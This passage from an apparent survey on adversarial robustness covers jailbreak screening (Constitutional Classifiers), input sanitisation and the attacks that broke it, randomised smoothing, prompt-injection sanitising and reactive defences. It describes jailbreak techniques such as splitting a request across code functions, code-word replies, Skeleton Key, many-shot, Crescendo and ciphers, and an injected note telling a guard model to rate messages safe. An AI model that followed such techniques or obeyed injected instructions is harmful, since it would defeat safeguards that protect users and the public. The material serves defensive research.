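The theorem relies on a measure of distance between inputs, but a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, so the theorem leaves open how well screening can work for language models. A screen against jailbreaks looks for harmful content, and it can check the model's reply as well as the request. It does not have to detect tampering, because it should also block a plainly worded request for help with a chemical weapon.

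Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a screen of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on nearly all questions in a field, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reason that an amateur would need dependable, detailed answers to a long series of questions to build such a weapon, so one leaked answer is much less dangerous than a method that gets all of them answered.

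The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that names permitted subjects, such as the properties of household chemicals, and restricted ones, such as purifying controlled chemicals. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and applies jailbreak techniques to them, and another program generates further attacks from descriptions of known ones. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results, together with a large set of harmless conversations. The company can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data. Most of this is proactive, but using any known technique that outsiders had already used is partly reactive.

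The first system had two screens. One checked the user's whole input. The other estimated, after each token (a word or part of a word) of the model's reply, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and cut the reply off if the estimate rose too high. On a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its normal safety training. The input screen reduced this to 2%, and both screens together reduced it to 0.5%.

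Those prompts came from a bounty programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 took an active part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The best attempts mostly rephrased questions until they were nearly innocent, or produced very long replies that scored well with the automatic grader, so the scores probably overstate how useful some of the partial successes were.

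This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is too strict for practical use, so its results are little evidence of what a usable screen can do.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with rules about chemical weapons only. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in its training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. The refusal figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when applied to the prototype's wider rules. No bounty hunters had attacked the improved version, so the system with the best figures for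 refusals and computation is not the one with the strongest evidence of robustness.

Anthropic's accounts of the bounty programme differ. The 2025 paper discounts one report of an apparent universal jailbreak because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the screen had triggered. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme. It may refer to a different test, since The Decoder reported that Anthropic also opened a demonstration version to outside attackers from 3 to 10 February 2025.

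### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words in its reply, such as "food flavourings" for chemicals. The scattered question looked like harmless code to the input screen, and the disguised reply looked like harmless talk about food to the output screen.

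Such disguises also impair the model's performance. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between the two reduced scores, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that impair performance less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request that prompted it. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of screens, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm only sends the exchange to the second stage. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

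The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the internal activations Claude already computes while generating text. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify an exchange while it is still in progress. If two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, standard training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the score z over 16 tokens and give position t a weight proportional to exp(z_t/τ), where τ is a constant. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then have almost no weight, while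 a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a heavy penalty.

If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic. The probe's and classifier's errors are more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, which matters for the reason given in the base-rate example.

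The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues reported. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output screens | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
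| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The ranking by robustness is much less certain because the counts are small. At the cascade's rate, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, so finding one in the final system is little evidence that it is stronger than the cascade. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. That comparison is firmer, although the questions, bounties and guarded models varied.

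Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025. The new design accounts for little of that drop, since their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system would have refused in a month-long trial on live conversations, so it includes any real attacks. At that rate, a million requests would produce 500 refusals. If 100 of those requests were attacks and the screen caught 95, about one refusal in five would be justified, a great improvement on one in fifty.

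No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts found one with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand attackers with more skill and better tools.

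## Sanitising inputs before classification

A screen that flags an innocent input turns a user away or takes up a reviewer's time. Sanitisation avoids this by altering the input and passing it on, so the system always gives an answer. In the notation used earlier, the system returns f(T(x)), where T is the sanitiser. Image researchers usually call this purification. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) lists it beside robust training and detection as one of three main approaches that offer no proof of robustness. A defender can put a sanitiser in front of an existing model without retraining it, which makes the method practical.

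A sanitiser must remove the attack, so that f(T(x′)) = f(T(x)) for every permitted x′, and keep the information the task needs, so that f(T(x)) is still the correct label. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Turning every image into the same grey square removes every attack, and leaving every image unchanged keeps all the information.

### Fixed simplification

The simplest sanitisers discard detail by a fixed rule. One such rule, which feature squeezing also uses to detect attacks, reduces the number of colour levels. Suppose T rounds each brightness value from 0 to 255 down to a multiple of 32, so a pixel of value 100 becomes 96. If an attacker raises the pixel to 108, T still rounds it to 96, which removes the change. But if the attacker lowers it to 92, T rounds it to 64, which turns a change of 8 into a change of 32.

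Of the 32 values in each band, 8 are close enough to the lower edge for a reduction of 8 to cross it. If pixel values are evenly spread, a quarter of the pixels therefore drop by 32 and the rest do not change. The average drop is 8, the same as without the sanitiser. A linear classifier adds up these changes, so on average the sanitiser does not reduce the attack's effect on it.

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely. This removes some attacks, because many consist of fine detail, but an attacker who knows about the compression can look for changes that survive it.

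### Projection onto normal data

Other sanitisers learn what normal inputs look like and alter each input to resemble them. The "reformer" in MagNet, a 2017 defence, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal images, it should rebuild their usual features and lose the attacker's additions. PixelDefend instead searches near the input for the image to which a generative model assigns the highest probability.

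Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that produces an image from a list of numbers z. It replaces the input with the closest image that the generator can make:

T(x) = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖G(z) − x‖.

All three methods assume that adversarial examples lie away from normal data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested this assumption on handwritten digits and found images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce and that looked like the original digit, but that the classifier still got wrong. A perfect projection would return these images unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and moves them slightly, which was enough to make the attack fail. A different attack on the real system succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining protection seems to come partly from errors in the projection, so improving the projection could weaken the defence.

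MagNet's autoencoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can target it and the classifier together as a single network. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that MagNet was not robust.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on deep networks follow the gradient of the loss. In the rounding example, a tiny change to a pixel of value 100 has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. Lowering the same pixel by 5 would move it down a whole level, but the gradient no longer points to this harmful change. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes a defence look strong because a gradient-based test counts an image as robust when the attack fails to find a harmful change.

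*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence's design can obfuscate gradients, and how an attacker can respond.

| What happens to the gradient | Typical cause | The attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing or wrong ("shattered") | Rounding or JPEG compression | Replace the sanitiser with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| It changes at random | Random resizing of the image | Average the gradient over many random draws |
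| It shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | A long loop of computation, as in PixelDefend | Search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, or approximate the loop |

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the method for shattered gradients, is easiest to apply when T changes the image very little. The attacker runs the image through T as normal, computes the classifier's gradient at T(x), and uses it as if it were the gradient at x. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Averaging over random draws is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

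The study examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. Their inventors claimed, without proof, that the defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set for the attacker. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

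Several sanitisers failed against new attacks. One team tested five transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, and the best kept accuracy above 60%. A new attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Another team resized and padded each image at random and reported 32.8% accuracy on images the model had originally classified correctly. The team considered an attack on a larger range of random choices computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over those choices reduced accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

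Obfuscation can also weaken a sound defence. Thermometer encoding, which represents each pixel as a row of ones followed by zeros, was reported to reach 80% robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training. A later attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The combined model had trained on attacks that the encoding had weakened, so it learned to resist only weak attacks.

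The study lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

The last sign should be impossible, since an unlimited attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The signs can expose a bad test, but their absence is only weak evidence that a test is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences obfuscate gradients without showing any of the signs.

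### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a sanitiser called DiffPure. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t*, between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Mix the input x with random noise ε: x(t*) = √α·x + √(1−α)·ε, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. (This ε is noise, not the attacker's budget.)
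3. Run the denoiser back from t* to 0. At each step it estimates the noise in the image, removes a little, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. Under a common noise schedule, α is then about 0.9, and the typical noise on each pixel value is about 40 on the 0–255 scale, five times the attacker's budget of 8. Because the noise is random, its effects on the classifier largely cancel out, but it is large enough to mask the attacker's finely tuned pattern. The denoiser then fills in plausible detail from the broad shapes that remain.

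The defender has to choose the noise level carefully. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and attacked images further apart, which favours a high t*. But noise also removes the features that identify the object, and the denoiser may replace them with features of a different object. In the tests reported in *ADBM* (2024), more noise raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Beyond some point, robust accuracy also falls because the classifier can no longer recognise the purified image.

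The best level also depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues found that 0.075 worked best against changes limited by the maximum norm, and 0.15 against attacks that bend the image. DiffPure's training needs no simulated attacks, but a defender who doesn't know which attacks to expect cannot tune this level, which is the method's most important setting.

In its original evaluation on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64%, about 5 points above the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier. It also appeared to withstand attacks that defeat adversarial training. Against attacks that bend the image, for example, its robust accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a model trained on maximum-norm attacks.

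### What stronger tests of DiffPure found

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids this storage by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver.

Instead of using the adjoint method, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the denoiser with a version that takes fewer, larger steps, and computed the gradient directly. Under PGD averaged over random noise, robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the new gradients. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, was a poor test of this randomised defence because it was weaker than PGD, leaving robust accuracy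 at 63.60% even with the new gradients.

BPDA did worse still, leaving 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. The attack computes gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. This is a good approximation for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image very little, but it gives the wrong gradient for diffusion purification, which changes even clean images considerably.

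The table shows successive results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Small gaps between the rows mean little because the purifiers and test images differ slightly.

| Evaluation | How the attack worked | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues (2022) | AutoAttack with the adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | PGD over many noise draws, approximate gradients | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | The same kind of attack with full gradients | 45.83% |
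| Liu and Wei (2025) | PGD with the defender's random noise known | 23.7% |

DiffPure's score of about 46% is below the 65.24% of the adversarially trained model it had beaten. Its weakness depends on the attack budget, and Lee and Kim still measured 79.45% against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5.

The lowest figure in the table, 23.7%, depends on a disputed assumption. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, obtained it by using the same random noise to generate the attack and to test it. Without shared noise, their purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD, or 59.3% when PGD averaged over noise draws. They argue that averaging prepares the attack for a typical draw, while each test uses one particular draw, so the attack is always slightly mismatched to the noise it faces. They regard 23.7% as the defence's actual robustness and the extra accuracy in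 the other tests as masking.

However, an outside attacker would not normally know which random numbers the defender will use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gave its attackers only the distribution of the noise. Fresh noise resembles the small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows, so 23.7% is probably too pessimistic when the attacker has only one attempt.

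Many attackers can submit the same image again, though, and the defence draws new noise each time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that testing only one draw per image misses this risk. They corrected errors in earlier gradient code, tested several purifications of each image, and measured robust accuracy below 17.19%.

The defender can respond by purifying several copies and taking a majority vote. If each of 11 copies has an independent 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time. But if the attacker can raise the chance of error above 50%, voting makes the attack more reliable. Kassis and colleagues found that voting preserved some robustness against attacks with the usual distance limits. They then adapted a method for defeating image watermarks and reduced robustness to about 0%. The method alters neighbouring pixels together, so noise is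 less likely to drown out the change. This attack takes a different approach from those in the table, so its result may not be directly comparable.

DiffPure still gives some protection in these tests because it compresses differences between images. The usual explanation, that it moves images back towards the clean originals, is wrong. Liu and Wei found that purification raised the average Euclidean distance from the originals on CIFAR-10 from 1.08 to 3.64. But for any one draw of noise, the purifier maps all the images near the original to nearly the same output. With 10 steps of noise, it shrank small differences to 55% of their size, and robust accuracy with known noise was 0.1%. With 150 steps, it shrank them to 20%, and robust accuracy was 35.3%. Compression comes close to meeting the requirement that f(T(x′)) should equal f(T(x)), without T having to recover the original image.

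Testing diffusion purifiers rigorously can take a lot of computation. One successful attack in *Keep It Real* (2025) took two days on two high-end processors. New purifiers still appear with weaker tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses it with full gradients so that the results can be compared with those of adversarial training. Defenders also need computation to run purifiers, and Nie and colleagues concede that purification is too slow for real-time tasks.

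### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the input, but its guarantee does not depend on any attack failing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier, g, from an existing one, f. To classify x, the system makes many copies of it, adds separate random noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them with f, and returns the most common label.

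Suppose that f gives this label to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. If p were 0.9, R would be 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels for the defender, in which a flat boundary separates the inputs that f labels one way from those it labels another. If noise leaves a copy of x on the original side with probability p, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving x a distance r towards the boundary reduces that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 reduces it from 0.99 to about 0.91, and a move of 1.16 reduces it to one half. Because the proof covers every change within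 R, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about f, and it does not rely on masked gradients.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. No one can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it from samples. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the defender needs about 690 copies to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. Doubling the radius at the same σ would take about four million copies. Raising σ takes less computation, but f then has to classify noisier images, which lowers its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images as correct within a radius of 0.5.

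That radius is small for a large image. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values, and changing every one by 4/255, the usual budget, gives a Euclidean distance of about 6. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to a third of one brightness step per value. The gap is narrower for small images, but changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, still outside the radius of 1.16 in the example.

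Smoothing with this kind of noise certifies only a Euclidean ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that certify other shapes, along with several negative results. Rotating an image or covering part of a sign usually moves the input far outside the certified radius. A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) considers attacked images that lie so far inside the wrong class that the smoothed classifier certifies the wrong label for the region around them.

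### Normalising and paraphrasing text

Text sanitisers can block some classes of attack completely. A spammer may replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter or insert invisible characters into a word. A normaliser maps all these variants to one standard spelling. If each letter of a five-letter word has three lookalikes, the attacker can write the word in 1,024 ways, but after normalisation the filter receives only one. These changes therefore do not help even an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works. StruQ's front end, described earlier, gives similar protection by deleting imitations of the symbols that separate instructions from data.

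The list protects only against the variants it contains, and longer lists do more damage to legitimate text. Converting "4" to "a" would repair "cha4p" only by guessing at a misspelling, and it would turn "MP4" into "MPa". Replacing every Cyrillic lookalike would corrupt Russian text, so a normaliser has to check the language of the surrounding words.

Paraphrasing is a broader method, in which a second language model rewrites the input before it reaches the main model. It should disrupt attacks such as those GCG finds, since these depend on an exact string of fragments. It is much less suited to attacks in fluent prose, such as jailbreaks and injected instructions, because these work through their meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. Paraphrasing also alters text whose exact wording matters, such as program code, quotations and contracts.

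The paraphraser is also open to attack. In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, an unmodified Llama model usually failed when asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out. An ordinary model used as a sanitiser might therefore obey many of the instructions it was supposed to rewrite, so a defender would need to harden it first. Diffusion purifiers have a similar weakness, because an attack that follows the gradient through the whole system can exploit the purifier as well as the classifier.

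### Removing injected instructions

A sanitiser can try to defend against prompt injection by finding instructions in retrieved material and deleting them before the main model reads it. This is harder than cleaning an image, where the attacker's perturbation isn't part of the legitimate content. Much legitimate text consists of instructions, such as recipes, commands in software manuals and requests in colleagues' emails.

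An email might read, "Please forward the March invoice to the accounts team." An agent asked to deal with the requests in the user's inbox needs this sentence, but if the user has asked only for the date of the next meeting, forwarding the invoice would be an unauthorised action. A sanitiser that receives only the email cannot treat it correctly in both cases. It also needs the user's request, and sometimes information about whether the sender has the authority to ask.

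Even that may not justify deletion. If the user asks for a summary, the agent should not forward the invoice, but its summary should include the request. The sanitiser could rewrite the sentence as "The sender asks for the March invoice to go to the accounts team." This keeps the information and looks less like a command, but the main model still has to refrain from acting on it.

Small error rates add up when an agent reads many documents. If a sanitiser removes something necessary from 2% of legitimate documents, and a task requires ten of them, about 18% of tasks will lose necessary information. An evaluation therefore has to measure task completion as well as attack success, and should include tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions from a document.

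## Learning from attacks already seen

None of the defences described so far stops every attack. A reactive defender uses the attacks that get through to improve the system. The defender notices an attack, labels it, updates the model or filter, and checks that the update does not harm normal use.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an attack's first successful use until an effective fix is in service. Suppose a company takes six days to notice a new attack, one day to label it, half a day to retrain its filter, one day to check the new filter and half a day to release it. The window is nine days. Halving the time taken to notice the attack would save three days, compared with six hours from halving the retraining time.

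Even a short delay can let through many more attacks if the attack is spreading. If attackers use it ten times a day, a nine-day window allows 90 attacks. If they start at ten a day and double their use every two days, the same window allows about 520. Closing it two days earlier would cut that to about 250. Jailbreaks can spread this way. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how users discover a jailbreak, share it on social platforms and then adopt it widely.

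A fix is effective only if it stops the forms of the attack that attackers use next. Blocking a single misspelling such as "che4p" stops the spam only until the spammer tries another.

Checking the update also takes time, but skipping the check is risky. Cunningham and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's newer jailbreak screens, found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier worked. They recommend testing the system end to end. They also recommend regular attacks by human testers, because developers who rely on synthetic tests can overfit the screen to a limited set of cases.

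### A game between attacker and defender

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) analysed an abstract model in which a purely reactive learner can compete with proactive security. The model concerns a company's security budget rather than a classifier.

The model represents a company's computers as a network of states, such as "the attacker controls the web server" and "the attacker controls the customer database". An attack is a path through these states, and each state has a reward for the attacker. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the steps between states. Spending d(e) on step e makes that step more expensive for the attacker, who pays

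cost = sum of d(e)/w(e) over the steps in the attack.

Here w(e) is the step's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. The attacker's profit is the total reward minus this cost. Each round goes as follows:

1. The defender divides the budget.
2. The attacker, who can see the division, chooses an attack.
3. The defender learns which steps the attacker used and the attack surface of each.
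4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the rewards.

The reactive defender never learns the rewards and knows nothing about steps that no attacker has used. A proactive defender in this model knows the whole system from the start, but has to choose one fixed division of the budget.

The reactive rule shifts money towards the steps that attackers have used. If n(e) is the number of past attacks that used step e, the rule gives that step a share of the budget proportional to

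(1/β)^(n(e)/w(e)),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Take two steps with attack surfaces of 1, and let β be 1/2, so that each attack doubles a step's weight. After three attacks on the first step and one on the second, the weights are 8 and 2, and the first step gets 80% of the budget. Another attack on the second step changes the weights to 8 and 4, and the first step's share falls to 67%. In the full rule β moves closer to 1 as the game goes on, so each new attack shifts less money.

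### The bound

Barth and colleagues compare the attacker's average profit against this rule with the average profit that the same attacks would have earned against any fixed division of the budget. After T rounds in a system with N steps, they show that the rule's disadvantage is at most

B·√(log N / 2T) + B·(log N + m)/T,

where m is the average of 1/w(e) over all the steps. This holds for every sequence of attacks and even for the fixed division that turns out, in hindsight, to have been best.

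Both terms shrink as T grows. For a system with 64 steps, each with an attack surface of 1, and with logarithms to base 2, the bound is 24% of the budget per round after 100 attacks, 6% after 1,000 and 1.8% after 10,000.

A second theorem concerns the attacker's return on attack, which is total reward divided by total cost. The return against the reactive rule is at most 1+α times the return against the best fixed defence, provided that

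T ≥ [(13/√2)·(1 + 1/α)·W]²·log N,

where W is the combined attack surface of the steps an attacker can take first. If the system with 64 steps has two such first steps, this guarantees that the attacker's return is at most double after about 8,100 attacks, and at most 10% higher after about 245,000. Few companies could wait that long, although the rule may do well much sooner than the guarantee requires.

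Every reactive rule approaches the best fixed defence slowly in some cases. Barth and colleagues imagine an attacker who tosses a coin each round to choose between two steps. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, so any reactive defender who spends the whole budget imposes an average cost of half that budget on the attacker. But after T tosses, one step will typically have come up more often than the other, by a margin proportional to √T. A fixed defender who happened to put the whole budget on that step would have done slightly better. The number of rounds needed must therefore grow roughly as 1/α².

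The second theorem holds even if an attacker facing a fixed defence would have chosen different attacks, because no sequence of attacks can earn a higher return against a fixed defence than the best single attack. The reactive defender therefore ends up nearly as well protected as the best fixed defender is against its worst attack.

The reactive defender can also do much better than a proactive defender who lacks information. Suppose only one of ten equally exposed targets is valuable. A proactive defender who does not know which has to spread the budget evenly, and so imposes a tenth of the cost on the attacker that an informed defender could. A defender using the reactive rule finds the valuable target by observing where the attacks go.

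### Overreacting to the last attack

The result depends on the defender responding gradually. Suppose a defender with a budget of 1 always moves all of it to the step used in the last attack. An attacker who alternates between two steps, each with an attack surface of 1, then pays nothing after the first switch, because the budget is always on the other step. If the defender instead kept the budget split evenly, the attacker would pay 0.5 in every round, so overreacting leaves the defender worse off by about 0.5 per round however long the game lasts.

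Under the gradual rule, the two steps' attack counts never differ by more than one. After 100 rounds the shares stay between about 47% and 53%, and the attacker pays close to 0.5 each time. The rule can also be too cautious. If β is very close to 1 from the start, the defender hardly responds to attacks.

Barth and colleagues advise security managers to consider all past attacks but give older ones less weight. The rule they analysed counts old and new attacks equally, so their theorems do not directly support discounting older attacks.

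### What the theorem assumes

The defender needs many rounds in which to learn. Losses have to add up across rounds without any one of them being ruinous, because a company destroyed by a single attack has no later round in which to use what it learned. The defender also has to notice each attack and observe it accurately, and be able to move money between defences without a penalty.

Barth and colleagues also assume that each extra unit of spending raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. They chose this assumption to describe a manager's overall budget. It does not describe a single patch, which may do nothing until it is complete and then stop an attack altogether. It fits retraining a classifier even less well, because training on one attack can change how the classifier responds to others. The theorem therefore gives a reason to learn from the whole record of attacks, but its numbers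 do not apply to spam filters or language models.

### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender of a language model can learn from a single example of an attack. They placed Llama Guard 2, a language model that screens requests, in front of each of GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They attacked these systems with six jailbreak strategies and prepared an altered version of each strategy to imitate an attacker who adapts after the defence changes.

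| Strategy | Version the defender saw | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translation, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
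| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple cipher or number code | Uses Morse code |

For each strategy, the defender received one successful example. Another language model summarised how the example worked and then wrote similar attacks with different harmful aims, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some attempts did not reproduce the strategy properly. The defender then updated the system using the examples, the variants and a set of harmless requests.

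Retraining the guard on this material worked best of the five methods. Averaged across the models, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. These are relative reductions, so if half of all attempts had succeeded before the update, 0.2% would succeed afterwards on the same strategies and 3.2% on the altered ones.

Much of the improvement came from the variants. A guard retrained only on repeated copies of the original examples still let through about 12% of attacks across both versions, compared with about 1.3% for a guard trained on the full set of variants. Another method had a language model write regular expressions (text patterns) to match the attacks. It worked well against the same strategies but much less well against altered ones, as expected of a method that depends on particular wording.

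All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for the retrained guard, and Peng and colleagues describe it as minimal. They had adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data where it was before the update. The harmless requests used for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the small increase. False alarms might be more common in a service whose users write differently.

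The study assumes that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has replied. In the experiments, another language model made this judgement, and the defender treated it as correct. The results therefore measure how well an update works once the defender has noticed and labelled an attack, and those two steps took seven of the nine days in the earlier example.

The altered attacks were also fixed in advance. Nobody studied the retrained guard and designed a new attack against it. Peng and colleagues leave such attackers to further research, though their own preparations suggest that they matter. The original guard blocked all ordinary many-shot attacks, so the researchers added a note to each message telling the guard to rate it as safe, and the guard followed that instruction.

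Peng and colleagues add that rapid response may be inadequate when a single reply could cause serious harm. It suits misuse that requires a long series of answers, because the defender has time to act before the attacker has them all. Barth and colleagues set a similar condition, that no single attack should be ruinous.

### Detectors that label their own training data

Piet and colleagues followed jailbreaks for longer, using about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

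Retraining every week prevented almost all of this decline. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that never changed caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, and the retrained one caught 99.7%. The result was the same whether people or the previous week's detector labelled each week's requests. Using the detector's own labels, called self-training, would remove human labelling, one of the slowest and most expensive parts of the reactive cycle.

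Self-training works only if the detector is accurate at the start and keeps up with new attacks. A detector that started with one week of human-labelled data and retrained monthly on its own labels caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. One that never retrained caught 95.5%, and one retrained monthly on human labels caught 99.8%.

The data also made the task easier than it might be in practice. Most jailbreak attempts combine one of 76 published jailbreaks with a harmful request, and Piet and colleagues used votes on a website to estimate how often people used each jailbreak. Many later attempts therefore repeat a jailbreak the detector had already seen. Piet and colleagues also assume attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it.

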